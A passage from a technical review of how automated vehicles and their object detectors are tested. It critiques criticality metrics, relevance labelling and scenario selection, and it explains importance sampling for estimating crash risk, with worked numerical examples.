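The last two are planner-based, like PKL, but simpler, and they did worst. A crude weighting by distance did best. With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.44 to 0.92, and it should be wider because the 16 were eight designs, each at two stages of training. A different planner might also produce a different order.

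In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tested PKL by adding errors close to the ego vehicle. On average, the score got worse, as it should. But in one scene at a junction, PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31 when they deleted the nearest car from the detector's output. They also compared PKL with a measure that weights objects by distance, path and time to collision. The two had a correlation of only 0.21 on the detector's unaltered output, so at least one of them must often be a poor measure of danger.

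### Simulated accidents

Crashes provide a firmer standard than opinions, because a vehicle that hits the ego vehicle was relevant by any sensible definition. In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) took 159 scenarios that end in a collision from DeepAccident, a set of simulated drives based partly on American crash reports. They checked whether each of a range of relevance criteria flagged the other vehicle before the collision. The criteria included time-to-collision (the time left before two road users collide if they carry on as they are) and SACRED, the set of motorway distance rules by Mori and colleagues.

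| Criterion | Accidents in which it flagged the other vehicle at least once | Frames in which it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-sensitive safety (most inclusive version) | 89.5% | 19% |
| Time-to-collision under 4 seconds | 97.7% | 35% |
| Time-to-accident under 1.5 seconds | 100% | 98% |
| SACRED | 100% | 98% |

(The results probably cover fewer accidents than the study states. No whole number out of 159 gives 97.7%, but all the published percentages fit a total of 86.)

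SACRED and time-to-accident, an older measure that depends on speed, score very well in this comparison, which counts only the relevant objects a criterion misses. The study did not check how many harmless objects each criterion flagged, so a criterion that flags every object in sight would score 100% in both columns. The same flaw affects one of the study's main recommendations, to count an object if either of two criteria flags it, because adding a second criterion can never lower the score.

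A second study by the group measured both errors, and the two winners did badly. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) labelled about 5.5 million objects from DeepAccident as critical or not. Recall here is the share of critical objects that a criterion flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are critical.

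Time-to-accident flags 97% of the critical pedestrians with a precision of only 0.09, which is possible only if at most about 9% of all pedestrians are critical. If 90 of every 1,000 are, the published figures mean:

| Criterion | Precision | Recall | Critical pedestrians flagged | Critical pedestrians missed | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0.99 | 0.03 | 3 | 87 | 0 |
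| Responsibility-sensitive safety | 0.61 | 0.28 | 25 | 65 | 16 |
| SACRED | 0.09 | 0.80 | 72 | 18 | 734 |
| Time-to-accident | 0.09 | 0.97 | 88 | 2 | 890 |
| The study's new pedestrian metric | 0.96 | 0.45 | 40 | 50 | 2 |

SACRED flags 806 of the 1,000 pedestrians. A random 806 would include about 73 of the critical ones, so by these labels SACRED does no better than chance. This is partly because it was designed for vehicles on motorways and makes worst-case assumptions by design. The new metric avoids nearly all false alarms but misses more than half of the critical pedestrians, which is a serious weakness in a safety test.

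The best results came from a random forest, a learned classifier in which many decision trees vote on each object. Over all types of road user, its precision was 0.930 and its recall 0.942. The usual way to combine the two is the F1-score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.936.

The study's abstract gives a score of 0.96 and an improvement of 275% over existing criteria. The lower score is the one to use, because it appears in the table of results and follows from the precision and recall there. It is 164% higher than the best existing score of 0.35.

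### Labels made from the criteria under test

How much a score of 0.94 means depends on the labels. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to label critical objects, mainly because there is no standard definition of them, so they created their own two sets of labels.

In the first set, an object is critical if three existing criteria all flag it: time-to-collision, a measure that combines time-to-collision with speed, and responsibility-sensitive safety. This is circular because any object that one of the three misses counts as uncritical, so the labels can't be used to find objects that a criterion wrongly excluded. Each criterion would have a recall of 100% by construction. The study reports a recall of 3% for time-to-collision on pedestrians, so its results can't rest on this set alone.

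The second set uses geometry. It takes the ego vehicle's path as known and labels an object as critical if it could reach that path in the time available. A pedestrian's reachable area is a circle whose radius is her speed multiplied by the time. This method does not depend on the older criteria, but it closely resembles the new pedestrian metric, which also gives each pedestrian a roughly circular area and checks whether that area overlaps with the vehicle's area. The metric's high precision may therefore show little more than agreement between two similar methods.

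The random forest has the same problem. Its inputs include each object's type, position, size, direction and speed, largely the same quantities used to produce the labels. Its score shows that it can reproduce the labelling rule. If the rule wrongly leaves out a cyclist, the classifier scores higher for leaving the cyclist out too.

The researchers also chose the classifier's decision threshold, the level of confidence at which it classifies an object as critical, to maximise the F1-score on the test data. Testers should avoid this, because it uses the test data to tune the classifier. But with about a million test objects and only one number to adjust, it probably raised the score only slightly. A bigger risk is that the classifier trained on near-copies of its test objects. Successive frames of a drive are almost identical, and the dataset includes each drive as seen from four vehicles,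 so this may have happened if drives were split between the training and test data. The researchers set aside 20% of the data for testing but do not mention keeping whole drives together.

### A more convincing check

To avoid circularity, a relevance criterion has to be checked against something other than another criterion, and the most direct standard is what happens to the car. A tester could run a simulated car through dangerous scenarios twice, once with full information and once with every object that the criterion excludes hidden from the planner. Any additional collisions in the second run would be evidence that the criterion wrongly excludes some objects, whatever definition of relevance it uses. The simulations by Schreier and colleagues suggest that this is feasible but slow, since testing one detector took three days on one graphics card.

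The scenarios have to be dangerous because hiding an object on a quiet road rarely matters. If 3,000 dangerous runs produce no additional collisions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate of additional collisions is below one in 1,000 such runs. This bound applies only to the kinds of danger in the sample. Scenarios based on reports of human crashes, for instance, may not include situations that are dangerous only when a machine is driving.

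Storms and colleagues object that this kind of check depends on the planner, which may have faults, such as ignoring cyclists. Testers can reduce this risk by using several planners and by including a deliberately bad filter for each type of road user. If hiding all the cyclists causes no additional collisions, either the planner or the choice of scenarios is at fault, and the check cannot show whether it is safe to exclude cyclists.

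Checking for wrongful inclusions takes more runs. The tester has to hide objects that the criterion includes and vary how they behave, because a parked car that is harmless while it stays still can become a hazard if it pulls out. The tester also has to hide objects together as well as one at a time, as with the two pedestrians crossing side by side.

Testers should report wrongly excluded relevant objects and wrongly flagged irrelevant ones separately, because a combined score can favour the more dangerous criterion. Suppose criterion A flags 99% of the relevant objects, but half of the objects it flags are irrelevant. Criterion B has 80% recall and 80% precision. B has the higher F1-score, 0.80 compared with 0.66, although it wrongly excludes 20 times as many relevant objects.

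## Dangerous scenarios and relevant scenarios

Dangerous scenarios are useful for checking relevance criteria, and many researchers also build whole test programmes from them. They rank scenarios by danger and run the most dangerous ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that these scenarios also reveal the most about a vehicle.

### Criticality and its metrics

Criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate parts of it with criticality metrics. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) defines these metrics as functions that take a traffic scene at one moment and return a number, or plus or minus infinity.

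The best-known metric is time-to-collision (TTC), the time left before two road users *A*₁ and *A*₂ collide if both move as predicted:

TTC(*A*₁, *A*₂, *t*) = min( {*s* ≥ 0 : *d*(*p*₁(*t* + *s*), *p*₂(*t* + *s*)) = 0} ∪ {∞} ).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their predicted positions and *d* is the distance between them. TTC is the smallest *s* for which that distance is zero. If there is no such *s*, the set contains only ∞, so TTC is infinite.

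Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a van travelling at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so TTC is 3 seconds.

A common version of TTC treats each car as a single point, so at junctions it can be infinite even when a crash is seconds away. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s, with their centres 20 and 21 metres from the point where their paths cross. The centres pass that point after 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, so they never meet and TTC is infinite. But if the cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, they collide after about 1.8 seconds.

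Giving the cars their true size solves this problem, but TTC still misses tailgating. Suppose the ego vehicle is 6 metres behind a lorry and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The gap is not shrinking, so TTC is infinite. If the lorry brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard one second later, the ego vehicle hits the lorry half a second after starting to brake.

Other metrics measure other aspects of danger:

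| Metric | Meaning | Behind the van | Behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | Time left before a collision | 3 s | Infinite |
| Time headway | Time until the ego vehicle reaches the place where the vehicle ahead is now | 1.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Required deceleration | Braking needed to avoid a collision, (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / (2*d*) if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed | 1.7 m/s² | 0 |
| Time to brake | Time left in which braking at 8 m/s² would still prevent a collision | 2.4 s | Infinite |

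Only the time headway shows the danger behind the lorry. For junctions, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other entering it. Testers can calculate it only after both have passed.

TTC also does not account for what the vehicle can do. On ice, where the ego vehicle can brake at only 2 m/s², its TTC behind the van is still 3 seconds, but its time to brake falls from 2.4 seconds to 0.5 seconds. If the gap were 20 metres, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the time to brake would be minus infinity. Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together and choosing them to suit the type of scenario.

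Even a good combination of metrics detects danger late. Westhofen and colleagues point out in their work on ontologies that these metrics measure what closely precedes a conflict, such as a small gap, and miss earlier factors like children near a kindergarten at pick-up time.

### Danger and information

A test is relevant to a safety claim if its result could differ between a vehicle that meets the claim and one that doesn't. A dangerous test may fail this condition, and a calm one may meet it:

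| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | A slower car cuts in, and the ego vehicle can avoid it by braking promptly | A slower car cuts in so close that no vehicle could avoid it |
| **Calm** | On an empty road, a traffic light changes and the ego vehicle has to stop | On an empty road, the light stays green and the ego vehicle drives through |

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and another car at 10 m/s. If that car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the ego vehicle would have to brake immediately at 13.3 m/s² to avoid a crash, which is more than ordinary tyres allow, so good and bad vehicles both crash. If the car cuts in 40 metres ahead, a vehicle that reacts within half a second needs to brake at 6.7 m/s² and can avoid it. A vehicle that takes a full second needs to brake at 10 m/s² and probably can't, so this test distinguishes between the two vehicles.

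TTC is infinite in both traffic-light scenarios because there is nobody to hit. Suppose the light turns yellow for 3 seconds when the ego vehicle is 50 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s. It would reach the light after 3.3 seconds, when the light is red. The vehicle brakes if it has detected the light and drives on if it has not. A tester who ranked scenarios by TTC would put this one last.

Whether a test is informative also depends on its goal. In the cut-in at 15 metres, a vehicle that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² hits the other car at a relative speed of 12.6 m/s, compared with 20 m/s without braking. The test is therefore useful for checking whether a vehicle reduces the damage, but not whether it avoids collisions.

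### Critical for most vehicles or for one

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2021) reviewed 86 studies published between 2017 and 2020. Most did not define criticality explicitly and only named the metric they used. The review sorted the studies by whether the scenarios they found were critical for most systems or only for a particular implementation.

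Heavy fog is critical for most camera-based detectors. A scenario with a car of a certain colour may be critical for only one detector, because of a gap in its training data. More of the studies looked for implementation-specific scenarios like the second.

Scenarios that are critical for most systems can go into a shared catalogue for testing vehicles from different makers. Researchers also look for these scenarios in criticality analysis, which Westhofen and colleagues describe as a search for safety-relevant features of traffic that do not depend on how engineers build the system. Implementation-specific scenarios are more useful to the developer whose system fails them. They reveal little about another maker's vehicle and may reveal little about the same vehicle after a software update.

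Zhang and colleagues also explain why a metric such as TTC can miss system-specific dangers. They divide a critical scenario into a triggering condition, which makes the system malfunction, and a safety-critical situation, in which the malfunction is likely to cause harm. Glare, for example, may prevent a camera from detecting the car ahead. If the camera misses the car for only one frame, the tracking software will probably fill in the missing detection. If it misses the car for longer, the vehicle may fail to brake, which leads to a crash only if the car ahead is close enough.

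TTC captures the short distance but not the glare. If glare affects 1% of driving time and the distance is dangerously short for 2%, and the two are independent, they coincide for only 0.02% of driving time. A tester who selects recordings with a low TTC would find many short distances, but 99% of them would occur without glare.

The choice of factors in the 86 studies suggests a similar bias. Of these studies, 81 included moving objects such as other vehicles, 30 included environmental conditions such as weather, and none included temporary changes to the road or its signs.

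### Realistic and relevant

*Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) reports ten interviews with 13 practitioners about how they choose tests. The practitioners came from four vehicle makers and three IT service providers in Sweden. All 13 had experience testing automated driving, and nine had worked for more than ten years, though not always in this field.

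Ten of the 13 interviewees defined critical scenarios as those that could cause harm. Others meant scenarios in which a function fails, or very rare ones. One interviewee objected to focusing on critical scenarios because testers often don't know whether a scenario is critical until they have run it.

Song and colleagues separate the realism of a scenario from its relevance. A scenario is realistic if it could happen, given factors such as tyre friction, reaction times and how people drive. It is relevant if it applies to the system and functions under test. For example, a car behind the ego vehicle could realistically change lanes, but one interviewee found it hard to say how relevant this is to a function that keeps the ego vehicle in its own lane.

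The study doesn't always keep to this distinction. It sometimes uses "relevance" to mean how likely a scenario is to occur in the ODD, which is exposure. A very rare scenario can still apply directly to the function under test, so it helps to keep the two separate.

The researchers found their interviewees through existing contacts and recommendations. The interviews therefore show which views exist in the industry, but not how common they are.

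### Crashes caused by drunk drivers

Some interviewees doubted that records of human crashes are a good source of tests for automated vehicles. Two people from one manufacturer said that crashes caused by distraction, fatigue or drunk driving are irrelevant to automated driving and that testers should leave them out.

A crash caused by a drunk or tired driver can still be relevant to testing an automated vehicle. Software doesn't drink or get tired, but a crash usually involves someone else, and the automated vehicle may be in that person's place. Suppose a drunk driver crosses the centre line and hits an oncoming car. An automated vehicle in the drunk driver's place will probably stay in its lane, and nothing will happen. Putting it in the place of the oncoming car gives testers a demanding test of whether it can avoid the collision or make it less severe. Testers should try both roles before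 they discard the crash record.

Testing an automated vehicle in the drunk driver's role can also be worthwhile, because a crash may have several causes. For example, a drunk driver may hit a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road whom a sober driver might have seen in time. An automated vehicle might also hit her if its detector has trouble with dark clothing.

Automation also adds new causes of crashes. One interviewee said that misuse was the main cause of automated vehicle crashes in the United States, but named no specific source, so this is weak evidence. Song and colleagues cite two studies of crashes in California, which both found that the most common type was a human driver rear-ending an automated vehicle. The studies suggested that human drivers were not used to how these vehicles drive. If so, a car following closely behind deserves more attention in tests of automated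 vehicles than the crash records of human drivers would suggest.

The records also leave out crashes that human drivers prevented, for example by slowing down on ice. One interviewee cited mechanical failures and aggressive behaviour by other road users, which people often anticipate. Testers therefore also need to look for such scenarios in ordinary driving.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

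Computer programs that search for critical scenarios often make the other cars drive so badly that the vehicle under test is not to blame for the crash. Li and colleagues collected figures from several studies:

| Source of the tests | Simulated crashes | Crashes that were not the tested vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, with the other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
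| AV-Fuzzer, a search program | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, another search program | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |

Li and colleagues treat such crashes as a source of false rejection, in which a tester fails a vehicle for something it could not have handled. But some of these crashes may have been fair tests, because a crash that is someone else's fault may still be avoidable. Careful drivers prevent many collisions that others would have caused, and how far an automated vehicle must do the same is partly a legal question.

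Counting crashes can also exaggerate how much testing has found. A program called DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in a crash. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest differed from those four only in objects that should not have affected the vehicle's driving.

A test can also be too easy. Suppose the ego vehicle has to merge into a main road where another car is approaching at the same speed. They can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. Even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car and never changes speed, it passes whenever their distances from the merge point differ by more than 10 metres. If the ego vehicle starts 50 metres away and the tester places the other car at random between 0 and 100 metres from the merge point, this reckless vehicle passes 80% of the tests. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance.

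They therefore limit how hard and how easy a useful test can be. They define one test as more critical, or harder, than another if every safe way of driving through the first would also be safe in the second. As a test gets harder, fewer safe ways of driving through it remain, until there are none.

For a merge, engineers can calculate the limits from the vehicle's acceleration and braking. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the merge point at 5 m/s and can accelerate at 2.5 m/s². The other car is approaching at the speed limit of 15 m/s. With full acceleration, the ego vehicle reaches the merge point after 2.47 seconds, during which the other car covers 37 metres. Without any change of speed it takes 4 seconds, during which the other car covers 60 metres. If the lengths of the cars are left out, this gives three ranges:

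| Starting distance of the other car | What the ego vehicle can safely do |
|---|---|
| Less than 37 m | Wait |
| 37 to 60 m | Wait, or accelerate and go first |
| More than 60 m | Go first without changing speed |

A test in the last range does not show how the ego vehicle responds to the other car. If a stationary vehicle is blocking the road after the merge, the ego vehicle can go first safely only if it also has room to stop behind that vehicle. It reaches the merge point at 11.2 m/s, so it needs another 10.4 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². A collision is unavoidable only if the ego vehicle can neither go first safely nor stop before the merge point.

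Some researchers use simpler limits. Song and colleagues mention one study that excluded scenarios where a collision was unavoidable from the start, and another that treated scenarios with a time to collision of more than 20 seconds as invalid for testing emergency braking.

### Passing the harder test and failing the easier one

If a vehicle passes the hardest test it could reasonably pass, it seems safe to skip the easier ones. One of the Swedish interviewees described using this approach to test sensor range. The interviewee's team looked for the worst case and assumed the vehicle would be safe in anything less severe.

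Li and colleagues checked this assumption in simulation with eight openly available autopilots. Four of them (Apollo, Autoware, LGSVL and the CARLA autopilot) consist of separate modules. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end AI systems, which learn to drive from sensor data. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. In each case, the researchers varied the distance of an approaching car and of a stationary vehicle further along the route.

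Five of the eight had safety failures in tests that were easier than one they had passed:

| Autopilot | Manoeuvre | Share of tests with such a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merge | 4.9% |

Apollo also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the merge tests. These percentages depend on which distances the researchers chose, so they are not failure rates on the road. But one counterexample is enough to refute the rule that passing a harder test guarantees passing an easier one.

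The three other autopilots were more consistent, but not necessarily safer. LGSVL failed at traffic lights from all four starting states, however far away the other vehicles were. All eight autopilots also made mistakes near the point where going first becomes safe, and often tried to go first when there was not enough time. At junctions with yield signs, seven of them did this in 47.5% to 71.5% of the tests.

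Li and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results to the way autopilots choose between manoeuvres. A small change in the situation can make the software choose a different manoeuvre, even if the change should not matter. In one test, LMDrive merged successfully in front of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

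Testing only the worst cases, however many, misses failures that occur only in easier ones. Passing a hard merge may show only that the vehicle can wait. In an easier merge it may decide to go, and the hard test has not checked whether it accelerates quickly enough. If a vehicle fails 4% of the easier cases, a tester needs to run 74 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

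Li and colleagues found a related problem when they started tests partway through a manoeuvre. In one test, the CARLA autopilot started at 5 m/s, reached 6.3 m/s after 2.7 metres, and crossed a junction safely. When the researchers started a new test from that position and speed, with the other car where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated less and crashed.

Braking was inconsistent too. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. None of the eight autopilots accelerated consistently in this sense, and only LGSVL braked consistently.

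Some of these differences may come from the tests themselves. If a simulation starts with the car already moving at 27.5 m/s, the car's software has no record of the previous few seconds, so its internal state may differ from that of a car driven to the same position and speed. Simulated tests often start this way, although real cars never do, so a tester can't assume that the results apply to a car that reaches the same situation during a drive.

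Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be consistent, so that a few tests near the limit can stand for many easier ones. They doubt that anyone can guarantee such consistency for end-to-end AI systems. Until someone can, testers need to test easier cases too.

Testing more varied dangerous scenarios solves only part of the problem. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* that testing only the most critical scenario cannot ensure safety in all circumstances. Their program searches for dangerous scenarios that differ in the angles between the vehicles at the most dangerous moment. This can uncover several kinds of danger, but the program still searches for critical scenarios and is not designed to keep non-critical ones, such as an easy merge.

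Their metric is also weak for scenarios without a collision, because it then depends only on how close the vehicles get. A car that creeps past half a metre away therefore counts as more critical than one that passes a metre away at 100 km/h.

### Looking for likely faults

Testers can also start from the faults a system is likely to have. In defect-based testing, which comes from software engineering, a good test is one that could reveal a potential defect with reasonable effort. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this idea to machine learning. Engineers first name a class of defects, then describe a particular defect precisely enough to separate the inputs that would cause an error from those that would not. Finally, they use a fitness function to score how well a test exposes the defect.

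The merge shows how looking for relevant scenarios differs from looking for dangerous ones. Suppose engineers suspect that the planning software always uses the acceleration of a dry road, 2.5 m/s². On a slippery road, the car can accelerate at only 1.5 m/s² and takes 2.81 seconds to reach the merge point, so it can go first only if the other car is at least 42 metres away. The faulty software still uses the limit of 37 metres. The fault therefore leads to a wrong decision only if the road is slippery and the other car is between 37 and 42 metres away. At 30 metres, which looks more dangerous, a faulty vehicle and a sound one would both wait.

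Sahu and Carlan tried their method on two image-recognition systems, one for cars and one for trains. The car system, which recognised stop signs, missed 3.33% of them in the original test pictures and 32.6% when the researchers added artificial snow. The train system marked the railway track and other objects in pictures taken from trains and trams. Its score, which measures how well the marked areas overlap with the true ones, fell from 57.68% to 43.87% when they added artificial fog.

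Sahu and Carlan consider new test data effective if performance drops, but this rule can favour unrealistic tests. One set of artificial images, designed to activate combinations of neurons that the original images had not, made the first system miss 98.33% of the stop signs. It was the most effective test by this measure, although a car may never encounter such images. They accept that engineers should check whether artificial inputs could occur in the ODD.

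Their railway experiment also shows why it helps to list likely faults as well as count what the tests cover. The original pictures contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%. But people had chosen the labels by hand, and the weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog.

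## Relevance as a share of total risk

A tester who suspects faults in both fog detection and merging has to decide how much effort to spend on each. A yes-or-no criterion of relevance does not help, because both qualify. Some researchers therefore treat a scenario's relevance as a matter of degree, proportional to how often the scenario occurs, how likely it is to end in harm and how severe the harm would be.

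### The risk sum

Let *p*(*x*) be the exposure of scenario *x*, meaning the share of all driving scenarios that take this form. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of harm when the vehicle under test meets it, and *s*(*x*) the average severity of that harm. The expected harm per scenario, or total risk, is

*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) · *s*(*x*),

where the sum covers every scenario in the ODD. This is an ordinary weighted average: the harm to expect in each scenario, weighted by how common the scenario is. The relevance of *x* is its share of *R*.

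In this made-up example, three scenarios account for all the risk:

| Scenario | Exposure | Probability of harm | Severity | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.0000002 | 20% |
| A child runs into the road | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.0000006 | 60% |
| A loose wheel rolls across a motorway | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 | 100 | 0.0000002 | 20% |

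The loose wheel is 2,000 times as likely as the cut-in to cause harm when it happens, and the harm is much worse, but the loose wheel is so rare that the two contribute equally to total risk. Their shares also depend on the severity scale, which somebody has to choose.

ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, combines severity, exposure and controllability. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) drew on it to define the "criticality" of a scenario as its exposure multiplied by the probability of a crash or other event of interest. Elsewhere, criticality usually means the risk once a situation has arisen, so "contribution to risk" is a clearer name for this quantity.

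### Testing danger more often than it occurs

Testers could estimate *R* by running scenarios at their natural frequencies, but this is very slow. According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), measuring the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to within 1% takes 10 billion simulations. A count of *k* rare failures typically varies by about √*k*, so an error of 1% requires 10,000 failures.

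Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The tester picks dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Engineers also use it for aircraft collision avoidance, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes. Let *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) · *s*(*x*) be the expected harm in scenario *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the frequency with which the tester runs it. Multiplying and dividing by *q* changes nothing:

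*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] · *h*(*x*).

The tester can therefore draw *n* scenarios from *q*, multiply the harm in each run by the weight *p*/*q*, and take the average. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously in one in 10,000 natural scenarios and in half of the tests. Each crash after such a cut-in then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. The estimate is correct on average if every scenario that contributes to *R* has some chance of being drawn.

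Some choices of *q* work much better than others. If a scenario always ends the same way, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) · ( Σ *p*(*x*)² *h*(*x*)² / *q*(*x*) − *R*² ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in this formula is at least (Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*))², which is *R*². It equals *R*² only if *q* is proportional to *p* · *h*, so the best distribution is

*q*\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · *h*(*x*) / *R*.

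This is exactly the scenario's share of total risk. Under this definition, then, the relevance of a scenario is also the ideal frequency with which to test it. The variance is zero, because in every run the weight times the harm equals *R*. (If the same scenario can end differently from one run to the next, the best frequency is proportional to exposure times the square root of the average squared harm.)

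Testers cannot use *q*\* directly, because it contains the unknown *R* and the harm in every scenario. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) explains that if all failures are equally severe, using *q*\* means running only scenarios in which the vehicle fails, which the tester doesn't know before testing. In practice the tester needs a rough idea of where the vehicle fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that learning this takes many examples of failure, which are scarce for a good vehicle. Many researchers therefore use a surrogate model, a simpler driver whose crashes they hope will resemble those of the real system.

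### An error that more tests cannot reveal

Suppose critical scenarios have an exposure of 0.0001 and the vehicle fails in 1% of them. If all failures are equally severe, these scenarios contribute 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one failure per million scenarios. Ordinary driving has an exposure of nearly 1. The tester assumes that the vehicle never fails there and runs only critical scenarios.

If the true failure probability in ordinary driving is one in a million, ordinary driving contributes another 1 × 0.000001 = 0.000001 to the risk. The true risk is then two failures per million scenarios, twice the estimate. More tests inside the critical set cannot reveal this error. After a million of them, the tester would typically report a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.02 failures per million, and further tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

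The same assumption produces nearly all of the saving. These are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the total risk with a standard error of 10%:

| True failure probability in ordinary driving | Tests at natural frequencies | Tests with the best split | Share of the best split in critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 million | 9,900 | 100% |
| One in a million | 50 million | 25.5 million | 1% |

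If ordinary driving is perfectly safe, concentrating on critical scenarios makes testing about 10,000 times faster than natural driving. If it is not, the best split between critical scenarios and ordinary driving is only about twice as fast, and it devotes 99% of the tests to ordinary driving. The tester could do better by focusing on the ordinary situations that cause failures, but does not know which ones they are.

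One precaution is to draw some of the tests from natural driving, which limits the weights, as Hesterberg (1995) showed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If 10% of the tests come from the natural distribution, *q* is never less than a tenth of *p*, so no weight exceeds 10. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) also draws on scenarios outside its library of critical ones. The precaution removes the built-in error, but rare failures in ordinary driving remain slow to find. With 10% natural driving, the tester in the example would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

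Even a method that excludes nothing on purpose can miss a whole group of failures. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that general-purpose algorithms can badly underestimate the risk of a system whose workings are unknown, without the usual diagnostic checks detecting a problem. They propose calculating an upper limit on the risk instead of the risk itself. Their method draws a boundary that is guaranteed to contain every failure if making a scenario harder never turns a failure into a success. Most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested did not meet this condition.

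### Training traffic to be dangerous

Importance sampling worked well for single manoeuvres. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used recordings of human drivers to model unsafe lane changes in front of an automated vehicle. They report that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging scenarios as 2 to 20 million miles on the road.

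Longer scenes with more vehicles are harder because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of every choice the other vehicles make. Small changes at each step can therefore multiply into very large differences in weight between runs. A 20-second overtaking scenario with three vehicles, recorded ten times a second, has more than 1,400 variables.

Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2023 with a method called dense deep reinforcement learning. They trained neural networks to make the vehicles around the car under test perform dangerous manoeuvres. Most training data is uneventful and contains little information about crashes, so they removed the states they judged not to be safety-critical and joined up the rest. The networks therefore learned only from moments such as another driver running a red light.

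The researchers then tried the method in simulation and with real cars driving among virtual traffic on two closed tracks in Michigan, one urban and one highway. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method made testing thousands of times faster and cut the miles required by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000.

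Two of the researchers, Liu and Feng, later proved in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that removing the uneventful data still lets training move the network in the right direction on average, if that data would have contributed zero on average. They add that a contribution close to zero is good enough in practice, and that telling critical from non-critical events is "non-trivial".

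This condition applies to training the traffic, not to measuring the crash rate. During the tests, the other vehicles behave naturally except at critical moments, so the car can still fail in ordinary driving, and that failure counts toward the crash rate. But such a failure is unlikely to appear because the tests include so little ordinary driving. If 10,000 test miles replace 100 million miles of natural driving, the car drives at most 10,000 ordinary miles.

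### Surrogates that fail in different places

The surrogate model determines which moments count as critical, so a bad one can leave out real dangers. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this by building overtaking tests around an overly cautious surrogate and running them on a less cautious vehicle. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the true one, probably because the tests left out situations where only the less cautious vehicle would crash.

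They then combined a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate, which gave the correct crash rate for all three vehicles they tested. They also adjusted the mixture as results came in:

| Vehicle | Tests in natural traffic | Equal mixture of surrogates | Adjusted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driver model | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
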